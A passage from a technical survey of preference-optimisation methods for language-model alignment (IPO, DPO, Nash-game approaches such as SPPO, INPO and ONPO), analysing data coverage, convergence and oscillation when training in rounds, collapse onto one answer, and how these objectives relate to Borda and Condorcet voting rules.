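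These results concern biased labels more than drift, because the reward models scored only the recorded pairs. Fisch and colleagues' theorem for learning from a reward model requires pairs that cover every possible response, so scoring new, unlabelled responses would have tested more directly whether the method prevents drift.

### Improving weak answers without spoiling good ones

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) gave the first version of the theorem that losses such as DPO and IPO cannot improve a policy on weak prompts without making it worse on prompts where it already matches the raters' proportions. This version is false. On a prompt where raters are evenly split and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, IPO's best gap is zero, so the policy still matches the raters. On a weak prompt where 80% of raters prefer a response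 that the reference gives only half the time, IPO at τ = 1 raises that response's probability to 57%, which is closer to 80%. The proof assumes that the best gap is the same on both prompts, but the gap depends on how strongly raters prefer one response.

Hu and colleagues corrected the theorem in 2025 by requiring at least one good prompt and one weak prompt to have the same preference probability. The harm can be large under this condition. Suppose 80% of raters prefer y on both prompts, and the reference odds for y are 4:1 on the good prompt and 1:4 on the weak one. Fully correcting the weak prompt multiplies its odds by 16, and the same factor moves the good prompt from 4:1 to 64:1. DPO produces this factor at τ = 0.5, and IPO does at τ = 0.11.

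The KL-penalised objective causes this problem, so fresh data would not solve it. With two responses, RLHF and the regularised Nash equilibrium also multiply the reference odds by a factor that depends only on the preferences and τ.

An offline loss can avoid the problem by using a different target. One version of EXPO, a 2025 method from Hu and colleagues, fits the policy's preference between two responses to a weighted average of the reference policy's preference and the raters'. With a weight of 0.2 on the reference, the target is 80% on the good prompt, which leaves the policy's preference there unchanged, and 68% on the weak one.

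This protection works only on average. With one label on the good prompt, a model that can memorise that label moves to 96% if y won and to 16% if y lost. The method also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, because no policy can match the raters' proportions when their preferences form a cycle.

### An equilibrium depends on every rival

Theorists measure how well a dataset covers a policy by comparing the policy's probabilities with those of μ. A simple coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of the policy's probability to μ's. If every response has a fixed reward, a dataset that covers one good policy can be enough to find a policy about as good. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) proves a guarantee of this kind for χPO, a modified version of DPO.

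Solving a preference game requires more data, because whether a policy is an equilibrium depends on what could beat it. Suppose μ produces a and b equally often and never c, and raters are evenly split between a and b. There are two possibilities for c.

| Share of raters who prefer | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a to b | 50% | 50% |
| a to c | 75% | 0% |
| b to c | 0% | 75% |

In World 1, always answering a is an equilibrium, because neither b nor c beats it more than half the time. In World 2, always answering b is an equilibrium for the same reason. Each of these policies has a coverage coefficient of only 2, but the recorded comparisons look the same in both worlds.

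A policy that gives a and b equally often loses to c 62.5% of the time in either world. The safest policy gives all three responses equally often, but some opponent still beats it 58.3% of the time. More labels on a and b cannot improve this guarantee.

Confirming the equilibrium in World 1 would require comparisons of a with both b and c, but not of b with c. This condition is called unilateral coverage because only one response in each pair has to come from the equilibrium policy, while the other can come from any rival. Huang and colleagues prove that covering the equilibrium policy alone is not enough in general when preferences need not follow a reward.

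The missing comparisons with c would not matter if preferences followed a reward and the best response were known to be a or b, since comparing a with b would identify it. The dataset also determines which of the two IPO should favour, because IPO's objective uses their average win rates against μ, which involve no comparison with c. However, the dataset does not determine whether c would beat the resulting policy.

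### Pessimism and its limits

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) applies pessimism to the preference game to handle incomplete data. Its algorithm keeps a set of preference models consistent with the data and chooses a policy using a conservative estimate from that set. If Worlds 1 and 2 were the only possibilities, the policy with the best worst case would be the equal mixture of a, b and c. Pessimism gives the best guarantee available, but it does not determine which world is real.

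The error bound for this algorithm contains a coverage coefficient similar to unilateral coverage. To judge whether the coefficient could be small in practice, the paper measured the KL divergence between two of Google's chat models, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it. The average was 456.4, so the probability ratio for a whole response is typically about 10^198. The paper concludes that the coefficient "probably explodes" in realistic cases and turns to online training.

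This suggests a problem but does not prove one. The coefficient depends on the class of preference models as well as on the two policies, and a preference model that generalises between similar texts may need much less overlap than the raw probabilities suggest. The two Gemma models are also proxies for a dataset and an equilibrium policy that nobody measured.

χPO builds pessimism into the penalty instead. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/πref(y), χPO uses the logarithm plus the ratio itself, which adds a χ² (chi-squared) divergence to the KL penalty. Suppose a response is very rare under the reference policy and its reward is 1 higher than that of typical responses. At τ = 0.1, the KL penalty lets its probability grow by a factor of about 22,000, whereas χPO's optimum raises it about ninefold. An overestimated reward for a rare response therefore does much less damage. With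 only one recorded pair, though, χPO still leaves the probability of unseen responses undetermined, because a condition on one gap cannot fix two probabilities.

The ordinary KL penalty also provides some coverage in a regularised game. A best response can make any text at most exp(1/τ) times as likely as the reference policy does. If the data come from the reference policy, a pair with one equilibrium response and one response from a best-responding rival is at most exp(2/τ) times as likely under those policies as in the data. This bound is about 7 at τ = 1 but almost 500 million at τ = 0.1. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) and *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) study offline learning in games with this penalty.

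### An opponent that reads the answer

Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, proposed a game that can be trained offline. One policy, π, writes a response y. A second, π†, reads y and tries to write a better response y'. The first policy minimises, and the second maximises,

E[p(y' ≻ y)] − τ KL(π† ‖ πref) + τ KL(π ‖ πref).

For a given y, the second policy's optimum has the familiar form:

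π†(y' | y) = πref(y' | y) exp(p(y' ≻ y)/τ) / Z(y).

Taking logarithms leaves the unknown Z(y), but here a copy of y can remove it. A response beats its own copy half the time, so subtracting the equation for y' = y from the general one gives

p(y' ≻ y) − 1/2 = τ [log(π†(y' | y)/πref(y' | y)) − log(π†(y | y)/πref(y | y))].

Everything on the right-hand side can be computed from two recorded texts, and the recorded label is an unbiased estimate of p(y' ≻ y), so the second policy can learn by least squares, as in IPO. The first policy's optimum is proportional to πref(y)/Z(y). Offline training can find this optimum too, because Z(y) can be calculated from the probability that the second policy gives to a copy of y.

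In this regression, the equation holds for each pair separately, whereas IPO's regression relies on errors cancelling across pairs. The optimum therefore does not depend on how often each pair appears, as long as the dataset contains all the relevant pairs and the policy is flexible enough to fit them.

As in the later Leader and Follower game of Pásztor and colleagues, the drawback is that the solution is no longer a Nash equilibrium, and a majority may prefer another response to the one it favours. The method also still needs coverage, because neither policy can learn whether a beats c from records that compare only a and b.

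### Why online training does better

If missing data were the whole problem, a better dataset should fix it. Tang and colleagues examined this in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (2024). At the same KL divergence from the starting model, policies trained online were better than those trained offline. The researchers then tested several explanations:

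- Coverage did not convincingly explain the gap on its own. Offline training still fell short when it used responses generated during an online run.
- The quality of the recorded responses did not explain it on its own either.
- Offline policies were not worse at recognising good responses. They were better than online policies at picking the preferred response in a pair, but worse at writing one.
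- The gap also appeared with a loss that does not contrast two responses.
- Making the policy larger did not appear to remove it.

The first finding is compatible with the theory of coverage, though the two seem to conflict. The records of an online run cover the responses that run's policy produced. A second policy trained on those records can drift toward responses they don't cover, and no new comparison will correct it. In online training, a response that becomes too likely soon appears in a batch, where the preference model can evaluate it. Fresh data may therefore be useful because it tracks the policy's own mistakes as they arise, which no dataset collected in advance can do.

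Fisch and colleagues cite evidence that online training helps most when the starting model is unlikely to produce high-reward responses. An offline dataset drawn from that model would contain few of them.

Hu and colleagues defend further work on offline methods. They point out that most comparisons favouring online training tested DPO or similar losses offline, so a loss without those weaknesses might narrow the gap. Their own experiments do not show whether it would, because they compare EXPO with other offline methods. They make a stronger practical argument that offline training is much simpler, which makes it useful for prototypes and for teams with little computing power.

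## 2024 to 2026: repeating the regression round after round

A fixed dataset doesn't adapt to the new mistakes a policy makes during training, and fully online training needs fresh text and a judge at every step. Many engineers compromise by training in rounds. In each round, they sample pairs of responses from the current policy, collect preferences on them, fit a new policy to that dataset by regression, then repeat from the new policy. Generation and judging can then run as separate bulk jobs, and the fitting step looks just like offline IPO. But each round determines the data for the next, and often the reference policy too, so the sequence of policies can fail to converge even when the loss has a single well-behaved minimum.

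### One rule for every round

Chen and colleagues describe such training with a single update. If π is the current policy and π_new the next one, then up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one,

log π_new(y) = α log π(y) + (1 − α) log πref(y) + η p(y ≻ π).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the current policy each round carries forward, and η is the step size. The right-hand side is IPO's optimum with the reference policy replaced by the mixture m(y) ∝ π(y)^α πref(y)^(1−α), the sampling policy μ replaced by π, and the regularisation strength replaced by 1/η.

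If the rounds settle, π_new equals π. Moving the log π terms to one side gives

(1 − α) log(π(y)/πref(y)) = η p(y ≻ π) + constant,

and dividing by 1 − α gives π(y) ∝ πref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ) with τ = (1 − α)/η. That is the condition for the regularised Nash equilibrium.

| Method | α | η | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining with IPO | 0 | 1/τ | equilibrium at strength τ |
| Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) | 1 − τη | below 1/τ | equilibrium at strength τ |
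| Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) | 1 | any | equilibrium with no penalty |

The effective regularization therefore weakens as the rounds repeat. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the apologetic email, with α = 0.9 and η = 1. The first round moves the log-ratio gap to 0.3, the value IPO gives at τ = 1. The second moves it to 0.57 and the third to 0.81. The limit is 3, the value IPO gives at τ = 0.1. Published experiments usually stop after three rounds, which in this example reach only 27% of the limit.

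### SPPO fits each response separately

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, started from a classical algorithm for games, multiplicative weights, which is the common rule at α = 1. Each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(η p(y ≻ π)) and rescales. In logarithms,

log(π_new(y)/π(y)) = η p(y ≻ π) − log Z.

IPO would subtract this equation for two responses to remove Z. Wu and colleagues kept the equation for a single response and replaced log Z with η/2, which gives the loss

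E[ ( log(π_new(y)/π(y)) − η(p̂(y ≻ π) − 1/2) )² ],

averaged over responses y from the current policy. The estimate p̂ comes from comparing y with a handful of other samples. A response that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability, and one that wins more should gain.

SPPO sets a target for each answer's probability, which IPO does not. In the email example, the reference gives the apology a probability of 2% and the rude answer 4%. With one label preferring the apology and η = 1, comparing each answer with both answers, and counting a comparison with itself as half a win, gives estimated win rates of 0.75 for the apology and 0.25 for the rude answer. SPPO's targets are then 2.6% and 3.1%. IPO at τ = 1 requires only that the two probabilities have this same ratio.

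The constant η/2 approximates log Z accurately only when the step size η is small. If two equally likely responses have win rates of 0.65 and 0.35, log Z is 0.511 at η = 1, close to 0.5. Wu and colleagues trained with η = 1,000, where log Z is about 649 and the constant is 500. The loss's target would then make the better response e^150 times as likely as before, which is impossible because its probability is already one half. At that setting, the learning rate and the length of training must limit how far the policy moves, as they did for IPO with averaged log-probabilities.

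For the headline experiment they ran three rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, using 20,000 new prompts per round and a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, PairRM. They tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own and a correction offsets its taste for long answers. The score rose from 17.1% to 28.5%. IPO trained in rounds on the same prompts peaked at 23.8% after the first round and fell to 20.1% by the third, while its answers grew from about 1,700 characters to 2,800. (The paper's text credits IPO with 25.45%, a figure missing from its own table.)

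This comparison puts IPO at a disadvantage. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues sampled five responses and trained on the ones that PairRM scored highest and lowest. IPO's use of a single preference label per pair is valid only when the two responses are drawn independently. SPPO uses an estimated win rate for each response, so the selection changes its targets little. PairRM rated the final IPO model above the final SPPO model, so IPO did optimise its training signal. Wu and colleagues think that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards length.

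Zhang and colleagues object that estimating one response's win rate to within 0.1 takes more than 100 yes-or-no judgements. This seems to matter little in practice. SPPO scored 28.3% with win rates estimated from two responses and 28.5% with five. PairRM also returns probabilities, which carry more information than single yes-or-no judgements.

SPPO's theorem covers a different procedure from the one used in the experiment. It bounds the duality gap, which in the game without a penalty is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate against the policy exceeds one half. With a step size proportional to 1/√T, the average of all T policies has a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The experiment used a very large step and kept only the last policy.

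### INPO keeps the pairs and the reference

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, chose α between 0 and 1. Since each round is then IPO with the mixture m as its reference, they could reuse IPO's derivation. Define the gap relative to the mixture,

h_m(y, y') = log(π_new(y)/π_new(y')) − α log(π(y)/π(y')) − (1 − α) log(πref(y)/πref(y')).

The update makes this gap equal to η[p(y ≻ π) − p(y' ≻ π)]. Squaring the error, and replacing the two win rates with one label as IPO does, gives

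(h_m(yw, yl) − η/2)².

INPO doesn't require estimating a win rate, so one judgement per pair is enough. Nash-MD uses the same mixture of two models but also plays against it, whereas INPO plays against the current policy and so never has to sample from the mixture.

INPO's theorem, like Nash-MD's, applies to the last policy. With exact updates and a shrinking step, that policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium after T rounds is at most 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)). The constant C depends on how far the policies move from the reference. If training starts at the reference, C equals 1 because the log-ratios never exceed 1/τ.

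In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds with a constant η = 200 and α = 2/3, so τ was about 0.0017. With those settings, the theorem's bound would take more than 100 million rounds to fall to 0.1. Starting from a supervised Llama-3-8B model that scored 16.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, INPO reached 42.6%, compared with 32.8% for SPPO and 28.5% for DPO trained in rounds. Starting from an instruction-tuned version of the same model, INPO led SPPO by only 2.6 points.

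An ablation suggests that the pull towards the reference explains little of INPO's ten-point lead over SPPO. With τ set to zero, INPO still scored 41.6%. Since it then has the same ideal update as SPPO, most of the lead must come from the form of the loss, the step size or the tuning. The preference model mattered more than the pull towards the reference, as INPO's score fell to 37.6% when the labels came from a Bradley-Terry reward model. The derivation assumes two independent draws, but Zhang and colleagues paired the winner and loser of a tournament among eight samples, so none of these runs followed it closely.

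### Rock-paper-scissors

Whether the rounds converge depends on the preferences as well as on α and η. Take three responses in a cycle, where each beats the next with probability 1/2 + a. With a uniform reference, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of 1/3 at every τ. Chen and colleagues proved that the rounds move away from this equilibrium and keep oscillating if

α² + a²η²/3 > 1.

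The formula can be read geometrically by treating the deviation of the log-probabilities from the equal mixture as a vector. Each round shortens this vector to α times its length and adds a perpendicular vector aη/√3 times as long as the original. The perpendicular vector appears because leaning towards one response makes the response that beats it more attractive. By Pythagoras, each round multiplies the squared length by α² + a²η²/3.

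Let a = 0.4, so that each response beats the next 90% of the time, and aim for the equilibrium at τ = 0.1.

| η | α | α² + a²η²/3 | Deviation after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (full retraining) | 0 | 5.33 | 2.31 times as large |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.985 times |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.863 | 0.93 times |

Full retraining is unstable. A policy that starts with probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33% on three responses gives one of them 97% of the time after a dozen rounds. In each later round, it switches to the response that beats the one it gave most often before, and an opponent can still beat it about 88% of the time. This happens even though every regression has a unique minimum and training finds it exactly.

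With η = 1 and α = 0.9, the equilibrium is locally stable, so policies that start close enough spiral in towards it, taking about nine rounds to halve the deviation. Even the best step size for this game, about 1.6, removes only 8% of the deviation per round. SPPO's rule is unstable at every step size because α² is already 1, which is why its theorem is about the average of the policies.

Engineers use far more aggressive settings. At INPO's η = 200 and α = 2/3, the condition predicts instability once a exceeds 0.0065, so a cycle of 51% majorities would be enough to cause it.

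### Why single gradient steps behave differently

Online IPO follows the self-play gradient towards the same equilibrium, but draws new data after every gradient step instead of solving a whole regression first. Near the equal mixture in rock-paper-scissors, one plain gradient step on the IPO loss with a learning rate of 0.01 has the same effect as a round with η = 0.13 and α = 0.987. At a fixed positive τ, the equilibrium is stable when η is small enough, so small gradient steps avoid the oscillation that complete retraining causes.

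Stopping a round early has a similar effect. Suppose training moves the log-probabilities only a fraction κ of the way from the current policy to the round's optimum. Substituting this into the common rule gives another update of the same form, with

η' = κη and α' = 1 − κ(1 − α).

The ratio (1 − α')/η' is unchanged, so the target is still the equilibrium at τ. Going only a tenth of the way to the regression's minimum in each round turns η = 10 and α = 0 into η = 1 and α = 0.9, the stable setting in the table. The match is only approximate in a real network, where different responses move at different speeds, but it probably helps explain why INPO and SPPO work with nominal step sizes in the hundreds. One pass over the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ may cover very little of the distance to the minimum. If so, a paper's η is a poor guide to how far its policy moved, and training each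 round to completion could make the results worse.

### A condition that guarantees convergence

Chen and colleagues also proved a condition under which the rounds converge from any starting point, for any preferences. They let a fraction λ of the samples come from the current policy and the rest from a fixed distribution π₀. The rounds converge to a unique policy if

α + (ηλ/2)‖A‖ < 1,

where A is the table of preference probabilities minus one half, and ‖A‖ is its largest singular value, a measure of how strong the preferences are.

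Substituting 1 − α = τη into this condition cancels the step size and leaves τ > λ‖A‖/2. For the cycle with a = 0.4, ‖A‖ is 0.69, so τ must exceed 0.35 when all samples come from the current policy. No step size satisfies the condition at τ = 0.1, yet the equilibrium is locally stable at η = 1, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Mixing in old samples satisfies the condition at τ = 0.1 once λ falls below 0.29, but the rounds then settle on a best response to the mixture of old and new samples, which is generally not the Nash equilibrium.

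The choice of variables also affects the practical advice. Chen and colleagues recommend a smaller α for stability. With η fixed, lowering α raises τ, so the added stability comes from stronger regularisation. An engineer who has already chosen τ should instead raise α, because that makes the steps smaller.

### When the rounds collapse onto one answer

Preferences without cycles lead to another problem, which Chen and colleagues call collapse. They consider strongly transitive preferences, which rank the responses from best to worst. For any three responses, the share of raters who prefer the best to the worst is at least as large as both the share who prefer the best to the middle one and the share who prefer the middle one to the worst. Every Bradley-Terry model satisfies this. The theorem also requires each response to do strictly better than the one ranked just below it against at least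 one opponent.

At α = 1, the policy converges to always giving the top response, and its entropy (a measure of how varied its answers are) falls every round from some round on. Even if only 51% of raters prefer one of two responses, each round widens the gap by 0.01η, without limit.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the goal. The top response is a Condorcet winner, so always giving it is the Nash equilibrium of the game without a penalty, which is what the algorithm is meant to find. But the policy loses the variety that the other 49% of raters might have wanted, and better convergence would not restore it.

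For α below 1, the paper gives a lower bound on the top response's eventual probability. Written in terms of τ, it is

1 − 1/(exp(λδ/(2τ)) − 1),

where δ is 1 − λ times the smallest difference between neighbouring responses' average win rates against π₀. The bound approaches 1 as τ falls, as one would expect, because a weak penalty lets any of these methods concentrate on the best response.

As printed, however, the theorem cannot hold for every reference policy. Take two responses, an 80% preference, a uniform π₀, λ = 1/2 and τ = 0.02. Under the bound, the better response has a probability of at least 82%. In the exact limit, the rounds multiply the reference odds by exp(0.3/0.02), or about 3.3 million. If the reference odds are ten million to one against the better response, its probability therefore settles at 25%. Such odds are not unusual for whole responses, since they amount to an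 average difference of about 17% per token over 100 tokens. The paper's conclusion that the choice of reference policy cannot fundamentally prevent collapse is right at α = 1, where the reference drops out of the rule, but when α is below 1 the reference still influences every round.

### Simulations on HelpSteer

To test both predictions, Chen and colleagues built preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset from Nvidia in which people scored responses on several attributes. They used prompts with four responses. For each pair of responses, they picked one attribute at random and used the logistic function to turn the difference between the two scores into a preference probability. After filtering, they had 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive ones.

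They then applied the exact update 3,000 times to each table, starting from equal probabilities. On the cyclic tables, the policies varied more over time as either α or ηλ increased. On the strongly transitive tables, the final entropy fell sharply, almost to zero at the highest settings. They found the same two problems in a parallel analysis of DPO.

The scores are real, but the cycles are partly an artefact of choosing a separate attribute for each pair. A rater who compares whole answers may weigh the attributes together and show no cycle, so the 118 tables do not indicate how common cycles are. Chen and colleagues did not train a language model either. Their simulation solves every round exactly, which is the case most prone to oscillation.

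### Updates that look ahead

The ordinary update rule adjusts a policy against the opponent's current policy, which is about to change. When the policies cycle, this adjustment always lags by a quarter of a cycle. Three methods address the lag by estimating the opponent's next policy.

Optimistic updates extrapolate from the previous round. At α = 1 the rule becomes

log π_new(y) = log π(y) + η[2p(y ≻ π) − p(y ≻ π_prev)],

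where π_prev is the policy from one round earlier. If a response's win rate is falling, the rule gives it less credit than its latest win rate would suggest. Zhang and colleagues used this in optimistic Nash policy optimization (ONPO), which fits two policies per round to the same comparisons with an IPO-style squared loss. In the game without a penalty, the duality gap of the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where ordinary self-play achieves 1/√T.

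The constant in the theorem looks too small. The theorem bounds the gap by 4√D/T for a step of at most 1/2, where D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose one response always beats all others but starts with a probability of e^−100, so that D = 100. Each round raises its log-odds by about 0.25, so after 150 rounds its probability is still negligible and the gap is still 1, while the stated bound is 0.27. The usual proof for this kind of update gives about 4D/T, which fits the example and keeps the faster rate. For D = 100, this bound falls to 0.1 after 4,000 rounds, compared with 160,000 for ordinary self-play.

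On AlpacaEval 2.0, ONPO beat INPO 42.8% to 35.3% starting from a Mistral model and 48.6% to 44.2% starting from Llama-3-8B. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, INPO was slightly ahead with Llama. The tested model was again the last policy, which the theorem does not cover.

In an extragradient update, the engineer applies the rule once to get a temporary policy, then returns to the current policy and applies the rule again, using win rates against the temporary one. In rock-paper-scissors at τ = 0.1 and η = 3, each extragradient round leaves 53% of the deviation, whereas two ordinary rounds, which take about as much work, leave 97%. Horwitz and colleagues proved that, in a class of regularised games that includes this one, extragradient updates converge at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. The guarantee applies to the last policy and assumes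 exact win rates.

A proximal-point update goes further and uses win rates against the new policy itself:

log π_new(y) = log π(y) + η p(y ≻ π_new).

Since π_new appears on both sides, each round requires solving a regularised game with the current policy as the reference and 1/η as the regularisation strength. However large η is, the update never increases the KL divergence from an equilibrium of the unpenalised game to the policy, because the equilibrium beats or ties with every π_new. With η = 10, the step size at which full retraining more than doubled the deviation, a proximal-point round cuts it to 40%. The difficulty is in solving the regularised game within each round, which needs its own algorithm.

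### A linear rate without the penalty

Regularisation makes convergence easier but shifts the equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, December 2025) proved that optimistic updates can converge without regularisation. After an initial phase, the last policy approaches an equilibrium of the original game at a linear rate. The proof requires that some equilibrium give every response a positive probability, whereas earlier work required the equilibrium to be unique.

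Rock-paper-scissors meets this requirement, but language models almost certainly don't. At such an equilibrium, every response must win exactly half its comparisons against the equilibrium policy, or it would not be played, so gibberish would have to do as well as a good answer. The requirement also fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner. The guaranteed rate also depends on the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability, which is tiny when there are many responses.

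The experiments used random games with 10 or 100 responses. Each optimistic update was a single gradient step on a general IPO loss. These updates converged linearly in the games with 10 responses and beat the alternatives in the games with 100. SPPO and ONPO took ten gradient steps per inner regression and failed to converge. The researchers lacked the computing power to train a language model.

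### Exploration and risk

All these guarantees assume that the win rates are known or easy to sample. However, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that INPO may never sample a strong response if it is rare under the current policy. They constructed a game in which the number of comparisons INPO needs grows exponentially with 1/τ. At τ = 0.01, INPO could use nine billion comparisons and still have at least an even chance of remaining a fixed distance from equilibrium. Their method, ENPO, adds a second policy to seek out poorly explored opponents and a term that keeps the new policy close to the current one. ENPO removes the exponential dependence, though the theoretical version needs very large batches.

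Their experiments also provide some evidence about how step size affects a real model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, INPO raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 28.6% to 45.8% at its default settings. With a step eight times as large and a quarter of the KL weight, it fell to 26.8%, below the starting model. A practical version of ENPO scored 47.9% at those same settings. Cycles cannot explain INPO's fall, because the labels came from a reward model, which ranks all responses in a single order. Large steps evidently cause another problem as well, perhaps because the policy fits a small set of pairs too closely before it sees new ones.

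Horwitz and colleagues changed the equilibrium rather than the method of finding it. Their risk-adjusted IPO loss replaces a response's average win rate with a measure that gives more weight to the opponents it does badly against, which moves the equilibrium towards responses that rarely lose heavily. Self-play with a single policy can still find this equilibrium, but the linear convergence rate now requires the KL penalty to exceed a threshold that rises with risk aversion.

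## 2025 and 2026: which response each objective favours

IPO and the Nash game can favour different responses even when training reaches its target. Both turn many raters' pairwise choices into one policy, much as a voting rule turns ballots into a result, so researchers have begun to judge them by the standards of voting theory.

IPO's score is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point on each ballot for every rival ranked below it. A candidate's total is therefore proportional to its average win rate against the other candidates. IPO also scores a response by its average win rate, p(y ≻ μ), but gives more weight to rivals that μ produces often. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium of the Nash game is instead always the Condorcet winner if there is one. The two rules can conflict because, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes,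 a Borda count can fail to select a Condorcet winner.

### DPO and IPO rank responses in the same order

DPO belongs on Borda's side too. Let r(y) = τ log(π(y)/πref(y)) be the reward that a DPO policy implies. If μ gives every response a positive probability, the optimality condition that Chen and colleagues derive for DPO amounts to

Σ μ(y') σ(r(y) − r(y')) = p(y ≻ μ) for every y,

where the sum runs over all responses y'. Now define

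G(x) = Σ μ(y') σ(x − r(y')).

The condition becomes G(r(y)) = p(y ≻ μ). G(x) is the same function for every response, and it increases with x because σ does. So a response with a higher average win rate has a higher reward. IPO's optimum sets τ log(π(y)/πref(y)) equal to the average win rate plus a constant, so it ranks responses in the same order. Both rankings order responses by how much training raises or lowers their log-probability relative to the reference policy.

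*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan and colleagues, contains the corresponding theorem for reward models. It shows that when raters differ in ways the data do not record, Bradley-Terry training ranks the options by Borda count.

The two methods differ in the size of the gaps. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so the slope of G is too, and two rewards must differ by at least four times the difference in win rates. At equal τ, DPO therefore separates every pair at least four times as far as IPO does, in log-odds. The factor of about four that earlier sections found for mild preferences is the minimum here.

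The result assumes independent draws from μ, unlimited data, a policy that can represent any distribution, and a finite DPO optimum, which exists whenever all preference probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Under those conditions, replacing DPO with IPO never changes the ranking of responses, including which one gains most from training. This holds even when preferences violate the Bradley-Terry assumption, which IPO was partly designed to avoid.

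### The four-response table

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues end their experiments with an example that appears to contradict this result. The example has four responses and a uniform reference policy. Each row below gives the share of raters who prefer that response to the one in the column, then that response's average win rate under a uniform μ. The last two columns give the optimal probabilities at τ = 0.1, calculated from the formulas above.

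| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Average win rate | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 | 0.117 | 0.0002 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 | 0.035 | under 0.0001 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.064 | under 0.0001 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.6875 | 0.783 | 0.9998 |

The first three responses form a cycle, and y4 beats each of them 75% of the time. The paper reports that at τ = 0.1 IPO picks y4 but DPO picks y1, because the 99% preference for y1 over y2 skews the result. According to the shared order, both should pick y4. Relative to y4's reward, DPO's rewards are −0.85 for y1, −1.37 for y2 and −1.11 for y3. These are about 4.4 times the differences in win rate, so DPO at τ = 0.44 would give almost the same policy as IPO at τ = 0.1.

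The DPO result may have come from ΨPO's formula with log-odds, which matches DPO only when preferences follow Bradley-Terry. But on the printed table that formula also favours y4, with an average log-odds of 0.82 against 0.60 for y1. It would favour y1 if slightly more than 99.6% of raters preferred y1 to y2, or if μ produced y2 about 30% of the time instead of 25%. IPO would still favour y4 in both cases. A small difference between the printed table and the one used in the experiment could explain the claim.

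Uneven data are a less likely cause. If the other five pairs are equally common, DPO's loss favours y1 only when the dataset compares y1 with y2 about 22 times as often as any other pair.

A small sample is another possible explanation. With one label per pair, y1 wins all three of its comparisons about 6% of the time, and DPO then always answers y1, whatever τ is. This would also fit the paper's remark that DPO ignored the regularisation on this table. DPO's optimum for the exact preferences does not ignore it, and gives y4 only 27% at τ = 10. But IPO would favour y1 on the same sample, so this explanation works only if the researchers trained IPO on different labels or on exact win rates. The published details are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the table as printed does not show IPO and DPO choosing different responses.

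### A case where IPO and the Nash game disagree

Suppose 55% of raters prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. A is the Condorcet winner, but only narrowly. With a uniform μ, the average win rates are 0.533 for A, 0.633 for B and 0.333 for C, so IPO favours B. The table gives the policies for τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0.259 | 0.705 | 0.035 |
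| DPO | 0.012 | 0.988 | 0.000 |
| Regularised Nash equilibrium | 0.538 | 0.411 | 0.051 |
| Nash equilibrium without a penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B does well under IPO because it nearly always beats C, and C makes up a third of μ. In general, A's win rate exceeds B's by

0.05 − 0.45 μ(C),

so A comes out ahead if C makes up less than a ninth of the samples.

Training on the model's own responses changes the result, because the first round of IPO makes C rare. If the second round draws its pairs from the policy in the first row and keeps the original reference, A's win rate is 0.537 and B's is 0.503. The new policy gives A 57.6%, B 40.9% and C 1.5%. Further rounds at this τ converge to the regularised equilibrium that Calandriello and colleagues identified as the fixed point of online IPO. If each round instead uses the latest policy as its reference, B keeps its first-round lead until A overtakes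 it in the fourth round.

The KL penalty also affects which response the equilibrium favours. At τ = 1, the regularised equilibrium gives A 34.7%, B 37.4% and C 27.9%. It too favours B, because the penalty keeps C common enough for B's strength against C to matter. IPO's policy at the same τ is almost identical, at 34.2%, 37.8% and 28.0%. A Nash policy is therefore guaranteed to pick the Condorcet winner only in the game without a penalty. In the regularised game, it favours the Condorcet winner only when the penalty is weak enough.

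### Choosing the sampling policy

Chen and colleagues asked whether a good choice of μ could make IPO respect majority preferences. They used a uniform reference policy and tested three criteria:

- A Condorcet winner should have the highest probability.
- Every response in the Smith set should have a higher probability than every response outside it. The Smith set is the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside the group by majority vote.
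- If majority preferences rank all the responses without a cycle, the policy's probabilities should follow that ranking.

They proved that no fixed μ satisfies any of the three criteria for all preferences. For any μ, they constructed preferences like those in the example above, in which the winner beats the other responses by small margins and the runner-up beats the third response by a large one.

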